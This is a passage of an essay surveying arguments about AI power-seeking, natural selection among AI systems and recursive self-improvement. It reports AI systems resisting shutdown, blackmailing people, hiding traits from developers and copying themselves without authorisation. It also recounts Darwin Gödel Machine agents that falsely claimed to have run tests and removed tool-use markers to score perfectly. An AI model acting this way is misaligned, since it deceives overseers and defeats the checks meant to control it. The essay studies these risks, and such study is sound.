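Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which it can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts for each step it is delayed. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent cares about the distant future. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off forever has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only that one state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two permanent states, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers, and if it can choose among nine, its power is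 9/10.

Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to keep their options open in any environment with the right symmetry, which means roughly that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. Many environments where an agent can be shut down have this symmetry. The stronger result, that agents head for the larger set of possible final states, applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that cares only about the next step shows no such tendency if the rewards are random and independent. The main results are about optimal agents, which always find the best plan. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but they leave extending the theory to systems that learn for later work.

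The nine tenths in the example comes from weighting every arrangement of rewards equally, much as the no-free-lunch theorem weights every problem equally. Developers don't choose goals at random, so it isn't the probability that a real AI will resist being switched off. If they trained an agent mostly on goals that reward being off, off would be the most powerful state by this definition. The theorem behind the example does show that a tendency to stay on can come from the choices available to an agent, without any survival instinct.

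*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that theorems of this kind assume an agent that adds up separate rewards over time, as in reinforcement learning, though not every agent has to work that way. It instead uses a more general decision theory and several definitions of power. Power is a convergent instrumental goal under each definition, though to different degrees, so the basic idea doesn't depend on the original model.

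### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would help with many goals with the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He adds that predictions of human extinction need a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would have the wrong goals, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to get more of it.

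Thorstad also doubts that capable systems will take instructions as literally as they do in the stories. In one of Russell's examples, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more drugs. Thorstad described this aim to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do if something got in its way halfway through a long job.

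Thorstad's argument works better against claims about extinction than against claims about self-preservation. An agent could disable its off switch without wanting to rule anybody, just as most people who would never rob a bank still lock their doors. He also describes an experiment that shows how an instrumental reason could turn into something like a drive. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys for their own sake. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad notes that the system was very simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer.

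### Planning without considering everything

Heylighen argues that neither of Bostrom's theses describes a mind that anyone could build. His reason is the *frame problem*, the difficulty of working out which facts and consequences matter to a decision without checking all of them. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill a 500-word answer with words from a vocabulary of 10,000. No computer could examine every possibility in either case, and the real world has far more.

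Animals cope because their values determine what they notice. Heylighen says language models cope because they have learned from human writing which next steps are plausible, and human values come with that knowledge. If you ask a model to design an efficient paperclip factory, it won't suggest using people as raw material. A mind with a single goal kept apart from its knowledge would have no such filter. If it decided to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds. It would also have to work out how its solutions interact; for example, replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust.

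Defenders can reply that an agent doesn't need a perfect plan, only one good enough to work. Chess programs examine a tiny fraction of those 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences and still beat the best human players. They need something like values to guide the search, as Heylighen says, because they have to judge which positions look promising, but those judgements are only about winning at chess. An agent's sense of what is relevant has to suit its goal but needn't include concern for people. For example, knowing a computer network's weaknesses is equally useful to people defending it and people breaking into it.

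An agent also doesn't have to list every possible obstacle to notice one. If it reads that someone will shut it down at five o'clock, it has only a few options to compare. Heylighen himself describes how an AI might try to save a user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He thinks developers can prevent this by training the AI to reject such methods. He may be right, but his example implies that an ordinary language model could arrive at a harmful instrumental goal without solving the frame problem.

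Heylighen's argument is more convincing about which minds people are likely to build. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with values like ours. Developers of language models have instead started with human writing, which contains a lot about what people consider acceptable. Their systems are therefore more likely than Bostrom's examples to place some value on obeying people or not harming them. How much value they place on this depends partly on later training, when developers reward models for getting results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that seeking power often helps models get those results. If developers penalise power-seeking only when they notice it, they may reward models that seek power discreetly.

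## The view that competition will breed selfish AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection can produce ruthless behaviour without planning or malice, and he thinks it will do so in AI. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has to get from an ant into a grazing animal. The fluke makes its ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow may well eat it, because flukes that had this effect on ants left more offspring than flukes that didn't. This involves no reasoning by the fluke, whereas Russell's coffee robot protects its off switch because it has worked out that it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

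The idea is almost as old as the theory of evolution. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. As Boudry and Friederich point out, many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution drives life towards perfection, which made machines the obvious next step. Hendrycks doesn't need that assumption. His argument has two premises:

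1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information, often at the expense of others, whatever the motive. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. A combine harvester would also count as selfish by that standard, so the conclusion is less alarming than it sounds unless competition also favours worse behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking, as Hendrycks argues it will.

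To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection. They will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. They will resemble earlier systems, because developers copy old models, reuse data and designs, and imitate their rivals. And some will spread more than others. His example is web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and its replacement, Microsoft Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design therefore spread through a competitor's product, without biological reproduction.

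To show how this could cause harm, Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents open-ended jobs with different constraints. One company tells its agent not to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some profitable illegal ones, so it tends to do better and other companies adopt it. Meanwhile, overseers who haven't found a mistake for months stop checking. Hendrycks calls the story speculative and says that global coordination could prevent the competition behind it. But if he is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build safe AI, because others will build less scrupulous systems that outcompete it.

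### How fast a small advantage spreads

Animals usually take thousands of years to evolve noticeably, but the amount of change depends on the number of generations, and a generation of software can be very short. Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI agents in use cut corners, and that with each new release they leave 10 per cent more copies than honest agents. At first there is one corner-cutter for every 99 honest agents, and each release multiplies this ratio by 1.1. After n releases the ratio is 1.1ⁿ to 99, so the corner-cutters become the majority at the 49th release. The table also shows what happens if they leave 10 per cent fewer copies instead.

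| Releases | Share of corner-cutters if they leave 10% more copies | Share if they leave 10% fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.35% |
| 25 | 9.9% | 0.07% |
| 49 | 51.9% | 0.006% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.00003% |

With a release every three months, 49 releases take about 12 years. If agents made modified copies of themselves every hour, 49 generations would take about two days.

Hendrycks bases the general case on the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

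change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is how many copies a system leaves, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how far the copies differ from the original. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. In the example, *z* is 1 for a corner-cutter and 0 for an honest agent, and copying is exact, so the second term is zero. Corner-cutters' share of agents rises by 0.1 percentage points per release when it is 1 per cent and by 2.4 points when it is 50 per cent, so the trait spreads fastest once it is common.

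The equation has no term for who does the selecting. The covariance is positive if customers prefer corner-cutters, and negative if developers find and withdraw enough of them. Suppose both happen, so that corner-cutters still earn 10 per cent more copies but developers withdraw some of the corner-cutters' copies at each release. The trait dies out if developers withdraw more than one copy in 11, or about 9 per cent. If they withdraw 5 per cent, the trait still takes over, but needs 105 releases instead of 49 to reach half the population. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how much an AI's owner gains when it misbehaves and how often somebody notices, both of which are hard to measure.

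### Selection by people who want something

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI could meet all three conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them as fully as evolution in the wild does, and they accuse Hendrycks of starting with a definition that covers both and then drawing conclusions that hold only in the wild. In an appendix, he says that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. They think it determines the result. Many breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least don't breed from them, so aggression reduces the number of descendants a dog has under artificial selection.

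They also use "selfish" more narrowly than he does. For them, an AI is selfish if its own continued existence is an unconditional goal, regardless of what its designers want. The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different things, since a market could favour agents that mislead customers without favouring any that have survival as a goal.

Boudry and Friederich's main tool is the idea of "Darwinian spaces", from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a space with several dimensions, such as how accurately their members copy themselves and how far success depends on an individual's own features. The clearest cases of Darwinian evolution lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further out. Empires, for example, can outgrow one another, but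 they don't have clearly defined offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is a long way from the clearest cases.

| Dimension | Typical animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mostly small, undirected changes | Often planned changes, some of them very large |
| Source of inherited traits | A few parents | Any earlier system, including a competitor's |
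| What decides which variants reproduce | Conditions that nobody chose | People who choose what to build, sell and keep |

The last row matters most to their argument. Even if variants arise at random, an intelligent selector can keep the ones it likes. *The Origin* starts with breeders who select on purpose, moves on to people who improve their animals without meaning to, and only then reaches nature, where nobody selects. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* dates the test of domestication, human control of reproduction, to at least the second half of the nineteenth century. House cats only partly meet this test, since most choose their own mates. Current AI systems meet it easily, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

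The row about inherited traits is less reassuring. Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages borrow from each other freely. But bacteria often borrow genes from other lineages, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics. Open Forum suggests that AI could similarly find and add whatever code it needs to survive. AI evolution could therefore be less like animal evolution and still be very hard to control.

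People can also control selection without controlling variation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models people deciding which lineages get computing power, while the programs determine what their successors are like. This is still domestication by Boudry and Friederich's test, but the people are like a dog breeder who can only choose among puppies that the dogs designed.

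Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs such as the American Bully XL for aggression, and an army could breed AI to be as lethal as possible. They also consider the objection that an intelligent AI could work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish motives. They reply that this objection assumes the AI already has selfish motives, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce those motives, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

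This is a fair reply if natural selection is the only possible source of the first selfish motive. But the paper explicitly leaves out instrumental convergence, which could also produce such a motive. Once some systems have a trait that people try to remove, those that hide it have an advantage. In the example above, a corner-cutter that developers withdraw 20 per cent of the time leaves 12 per cent fewer copies than an honest agent. If it hides well enough that they withdraw it only 5 per cent of the time, it leaves 4.5 per cent more copies than the honest agent.

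### What airlines can teach about competition

Hendrycks expects competition to make companies hand over more decisions to AI and spend less effort on checking them. Boudry and Friederich reply that airlines compete fiercely too, yet flying has become much safer. An airline with a bad safety record loses passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had predicted that competition would weaken its safety standards.

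Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from aircraft and reactors in two ways. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list everything that might go wrong, and engineers understand its workings far less well. But for most of history, breeders didn't know how inheritance worked either, and although some of their potatoes turned out poisonous, humans still controlled selection. Boudry and Friederich see no reason why wide use or poor understanding should favour selfishness in particular.

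The comparison with airlines works because passengers choose the airline and suffer if it is unsafe, and because a crash is hard to hide. If a company's agent cheats people outside the company, its owner profits and other people are harmed, quite possibly without finding out. Customers' choices protect customers but not necessarily anyone else, which is why markets can produce both excellent cars and polluted air. Hendrycks makes the same comparison with companies that are very successful but pollute or treat their workers badly. Liability laws could make the owner pay, but only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to the agent.

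Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI that evolves without human control. They borrow a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, a walled "Robotic Park" where millions of robots fight over a factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. Boudry and Friederich would expect many generations of this to produce AI with animal-like motives that aggressively resists attempts to switch it off. They can't rule out that somebody will set up such a contest on purpose, or that AI will go feral by accident.

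Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI far more intelligent than people would keep evolving blindly, because it could design its own successors and would have no reason to submit to such a clumsy process. They may be right, but people would have lost control anyway. Boudry and Friederich concede that if deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, it would be little comfort to know that natural selection wasn't to blame.

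### Evolution in a computer's memory

In April 2026 Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought the argument to a much larger audience with a paper in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI (eAI) as AI "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution". They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. This is essentially Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

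People have already run ecosystem scenarios on a small scale. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, the computer viruses of the 1980s inspired the field, although they copied themselves without evolving. Steen Rasmussen then added mutation to Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory, but most of his mutants were too unstable for experiments. A year later the ecologist Thomas Ray succeeded with a system he called Tierra.

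Each organism in Tierra is a short program that copies itself. Copying sometimes introduces errors, and the programs compete for memory and processor time. Ray protected each program's memory so that the others couldn't write over it. He didn't reward the programs for doing anything useful, so the only selection pressure was to reproduce quickly. The programs got shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy. Then some became parasites, which Ray hadn't designed. They stopped carrying the copying instructions and ran their neighbours' instead. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* recounts that programs that exploited the parasites followed, along with forms of immunity and cooperation.

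Tierra is good evidence that blind selection can produce selfish behaviour in software, but poor evidence that it will produce intelligence, because Tierra's programs became simpler. Müller and colleagues think that selfishness without intelligence is dangerous enough. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that manipulates much more intelligent animals. It adds that AI and people need some of the same resources, so AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert some that people need to survive.

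Müller and colleagues' most important argument is that incomplete attempts to stop such AI select for the copies that are hardest to remove. Suppose a million copies of a feral program are loose, and 100 of them have a trait that gives each a 50 per cent chance of surviving a clean-up, while the rest have a 1 per cent chance. After each clean-up, the survivors copy themselves until there are a million again. The share with the trait rises from 0.01 per cent to 0.5 per cent after one clean-up, 20 per cent after two and 93 per cent after three. The first clean-up removes 99 per cent of copies, but the fourth removes just over half. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics similarly. A clean-up that caught every copy would leave nothing to evolve, so Müller and colleagues want human control over the reproduction of AI to be centralised and complete.

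### Breeding for wool and breeding for brains

Müller and colleagues don't think keeping AI in the breeder scenario would be enough. Breeding sheep for better wool doesn't make them better at opening gates, but developers are breeding AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving its breeders and escaping from them.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess computers haven't become harder to control as they've improved, but chess computers can't act outside the game. Dogs would support his case better, because breeders selected them for obedience as well as for coat and colour. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made domesticated animals easier to control. Developers likewise select AI for obedience as well as intelligence.

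The two goals can interfere with each other. Unlike a dog bred for gentleness, an AI system might study the selection rules and pretend to be gentle for years. Müller and colleagues also expect a trade-off between usefulness and control. An agent that asks permission before every step is easy to control, but most customers will get tired of it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues say that some current research is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, and their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Half of its name comes from the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the newer system tries changes and tests them:

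1. It starts with an archive that contains a single coding agent.
2. It picks an agent from the archive as a parent, usually one that scores well or has few offspring.
3. The parent uses a language model to rewrite its own program, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and joins the archive if it still works.

The cycle then repeats. The language model stays fixed while the program around it evolves, including its tools and the way it checks its work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that after 80 rounds the best agent had raised its score from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On Polyglot, a set of coding problems in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

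Müller and colleagues emphasise that the process is open-ended and also improves the agents' ability to rewrite themselves. Boudry points out that humans chose both benchmarks, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it reproduces. He compares the system to a corn breeder and Tierra to a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics, and credits the line to Anthropic's Claude.

Boudry is right that this is breeding, if the test is who controls reproduction. But in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, humans set the selection criterion and controlled which agents reproduced, and still got something they didn't want. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests, so the researchers selected against this. To detect false claims, they used special markers that recorded when an agent had really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled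 the check without solving the problem.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 together with *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026). The two sides mostly disagree about whether humans really control the reproduction of AI, and how much that control matters.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues objected that "domestication" implies a single breeder. Anyone can download, modify and share an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has made its parameters public. The original developer may have selected the model for docility, but a platform may prefer versions that keep people scrolling, and a criminal may prefer versions that get past filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

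Boudry answers that selection by many uncoordinated people is still breeding. Countless farmers produced the crops of the Middle Ages without a central plan, often without realising they were selecting anything. A criminal who breeds AI for crime is responsible for the result, as tobacco companies are for addictive cigarettes. Boudry also expects people with different tastes to breed AI in different directions, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all AI will become power-hungry.

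The comparison with dogs works only if people have no preferences in common. A bank, a hobbyist and a thief have different uses for an agent, but all three prefer one that keeps working when it meets an obstacle. If that trait also makes an agent harder to stop, it could spread even though nobody wanted agents that are hard to stop. Boudry's own example of medieval farmers shows that breeders can change a species without intending to.

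Müller and colleagues reply that as AI gets more complex, the people breeding it will have to judge it by its outward behaviour (its "phenotype"), and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If an agent does something terrible once in a million jobs, a test of 10,000 jobs has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If customers then give the agent ten million jobs a day, they will see this happen about ten times a day.

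In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but he points again to the breeders who managed without understanding genes. He also thinks current selection works against deception, because companies retrain models that appear deceptive. Retraining is the right response when companies notice deception, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show one way they might fail to notice it.

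Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. They say this ability could let AI move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem one, though they don't claim that evolution produced it. They invoke the precautionary principle, according to which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry distrusts the principle because it tends to leave out the harm done by avoiding a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the resulting air pollution killed tens of thousands. But he accepts that risks to civilisation might deserve special treatment.

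The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant people knew how such diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have foreseen every route.

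Boudry compares feral AI with computer viruses, which have caused decades of trouble but no catastrophe. But human programmers write the new versions of most viruses and human defenders respond, so we can learn little from them about programs that adapt without a programmer. He also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is a better point, since feral AI would at first depend on computers and electricity that people provide. However, a parasite with several host species can survive the loss of one. A fungus has helped to wipe out dozens of species of frogs and other amphibians, partly because it also lives on hardier species that it doesn't kill.

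One of Boudry's readers saw another reason for hope in how feral dogs differ from wolves. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. Escaped AI would also start out with the habits its developers had bred into it. How long it kept them would depend on whether they helped it spread and how quickly its generations passed.

Both sides agree that meeting the minimal conditions for natural selection doesn't make AI selfish, that blind selection over many generations could, and that nobody should release self-replicating AI into the wild. They disagree about how close developers are to that point. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.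 They propose checking whether the whole system around a model contains the working parts of an evolutionary process. An archive of agents that rewrite themselves has some of those parts even inside a sandbox, so this assessment could raise concerns while humans still controlled every copy.

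## Whether each AI system speeds up the building of the next

Singularity arguments do offer a process that would take AI past the human level, namely ordinary engineering. The environment doesn't have to favour intelligence, because the designer at each step in Good's chain of machines wants a more intelligent successor and tests for one, as researchers did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. How far the chain gets depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

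### How Chalmers keeps the chain going

Chalmers needs an extendible method only to get from human-level AI to something slightly better. To get from there to superintelligence, he relies on the proportionality thesis, under which each gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the next system.

McDermott objected that every extendible method eventually reaches a limit. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get past the human level, and that more intelligent systems will then find new methods. Extending one method is like climbing a hill, where progress stops at the top, but he thinks a more intelligent designer could leap to a higher hill.

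Nearly everything then depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers says so, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it. He supports it only briefly, saying that Alan Turing was only slightly better at designing things than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. If people could train a "superteacher" who taught better than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One flaw is that a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Pupils' brains also limit how much anyone can teach them. Chalmers says a defender can argue that AI design is different. That may be true,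 but Good's argument has the same form as the parody, so the defender needs evidence about AI to show the difference.

Chalmers has a fallback argument that relies on faster thinking rather than better algorithms. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and says it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories to enrich uranium, and thinking faster would not have made the construction take only a second.

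### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence and questions only the growth that would follow. He gives five reasons for doubt, starting with the burden of proof. The claim that intelligence will grow by several orders of magnitude at an accelerating rate is extraordinary, and fast growth often levels off. Under a famous 1960 model, world population would be infinite by 2026 if growth continued on its existing path. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it leveling off at about 11 billion.

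His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because the effort put into the research grew enormously.

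Bottlenecks and physical limits could restrict how much each AI system speeds up the building of the next. If engineers speed up the parts of a program that take nine tenths of its running time, but not the rest, the program can run at most ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

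Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

These are good reasons to reject an explosion as the default, but two of them are weaker than they look. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades even though ideas got harder to find, because companies kept adding researchers. If better AI amounts to more researchers, research effort could keep up with the difficulty in the same way. Thorstad replies that AI can't change how many easy ideas are left to find. That is true, but doubling the number of researchers can still produce more discoveries for quite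 a while.

Chess ratings are also a poor example of slow growth, because the scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure that grows exponentially, and the length of task that AI models can complete has since grown that way. The choice of scale is also a problem for Chalmers, because an "equal gain" in intelligence means little without a way to measure it.

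Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's example is more damaging. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success can't show that returns will hold up through many rounds of improvement. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design computers.

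Bostrom's more detailed model in *Superintelligence* sets the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). In one example, human effort alone doubles a system's intelligence every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

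For the example to work, AI must get easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Bostrom supports this with Moore's law, on the assumption that roughly constant effort produced each doubling. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant, and that a doubling of transistors isn't a doubling of intelligence. He also finds Bostrom's other suggestions unconvincing. For instance, Bostrom suggests that an AI might improve a lot by reading the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and isn't superintelligent.

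### Why clever people don't make cleverer people

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), an essay in The New Yorker, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares Good's reasoning to St Anselm's proof of God. Anselm defined God as the greatest being we can imagine and concluded that God must exist, since a God who didn't exist would be less great. Chiang thinks Good likewise tries to define something into existence.

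Good didn't claim that his definition showed an ultraintelligent machine would exist. By that definition, the machine is a better designer than people are, but it doesn't follow that it can design a machine better than itself, which his argument requires.

Chiang then asks what self-improvement would look like in humans, using IQ because believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a single number. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, that person would work out how to reach 400, and so on. If intelligence worked like this, we should see the same pattern at lower levels, where the problem is easier. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130 and some have 160, but none of them has found a way to raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100.

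The obvious reply to Chiang is that engineers can rewrite part of a piece of software and test a thousand copies overnight, which nobody can do with a brain. People of ordinary intelligence have improved AI greatly over the past decade, so the low-level examples Chiang asks for do exist, though in machines rather than people.

He has a better point about who does the improving. *Until Its Time Comes*, a partly dissenting response, quotes him as saying that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. This fits Henrich's view that people owe their success to accumulated culture, and AI progress so far has taken large companies and a lot of hardware. But an AI company can run many thousands of copies of a model and let them share what they learn, which is closer to a civilisation than to an individual. Whether the copies would speed up research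 depends on how quickly they used up the easy ideas.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

A simple model puts the two sides of this race together. Let R be all the research that anyone has done on AI software so far, and let A be the quality of the software, so that

A = Rʳ

The number r measures how much research improves the software. If r is 0.5, doubling the research improves the software by a factor of 1.41, and if r is 1.5, by a factor of 2.83. Suppose that AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to A. Each time R doubles, research goes 2ʳ times faster, but the next doubling takes twice as much research, so that doubling takes 2/2ʳ times as long as the last one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

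| Doubling of R | Months if r = 0.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| All later ones together | no limit | no limit | 7.2 |

With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would finish within about 3.4 times the length of the first, or 41 months. Nothing real can become infinite, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth before then. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and the software still improves without limit, but only linearly.

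Thorstad is therefore right that diminishing returns slow progress, but they prevent an explosion only if r is below 1. Nobody knows r to better than a factor of several. When progress is steady, one can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, take both to be tripling every year, which makes r exactly 1, the border between progress slowing down and speeding up.

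Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year if the estimate counts everything that goes into a model. If research effort triples every year, those figures put r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, between 0.4 and 2.1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) uses a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6. All these estimates come from a period when people did most of the research and had more computing power every year, so they may be a poor guide to what AI would achieve by itself.

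### Research that has to wait for experiments

The model leaves out computing power. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a thousand brilliant automated researchers shared one small cluster of chips, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

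Suppose that progress depends equally on the researchers' ability and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling only one of them speeds up research by a factor of 1.41. With the supply of chips fixed and r again at 1.5, doubling R still makes the software 2.83 times better, but research goes only 1.68 times faster. Each doubling of R therefore takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. An explosion would require r to be above 2.

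The limit is even stricter if good ideas can't make up for missing experiments at all. Cunningham and colleagues know of only one attempt to measure how far researchers and experiments can replace each other in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive.

Some improvements may also work only at large scale. To show the extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues use the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

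Here C is an AI's capability, A is the quality of its software, T is the computing power that trains it, and the minimum is whichever of A and T is smaller. With T at 100, improving the software from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. Real progress has favoured large scale to some degree, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers expected more chips every year and looked for ideas that would use them. Researchers who were short of chips might find different ideas.

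AI may also be good at improving only part of the software. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times more efficient, total computing use falls only from 2 units to 1.1. Even if that process needed no computing at all, the total would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

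In practice the number of chips can grow, because better AI earns money that companies spend on more chips and data, which improves AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in an economic model. In a simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads fast enough. But chip factories and power stations take years to build, and political opposition can delay them further.

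### How much AI has sped up AI research

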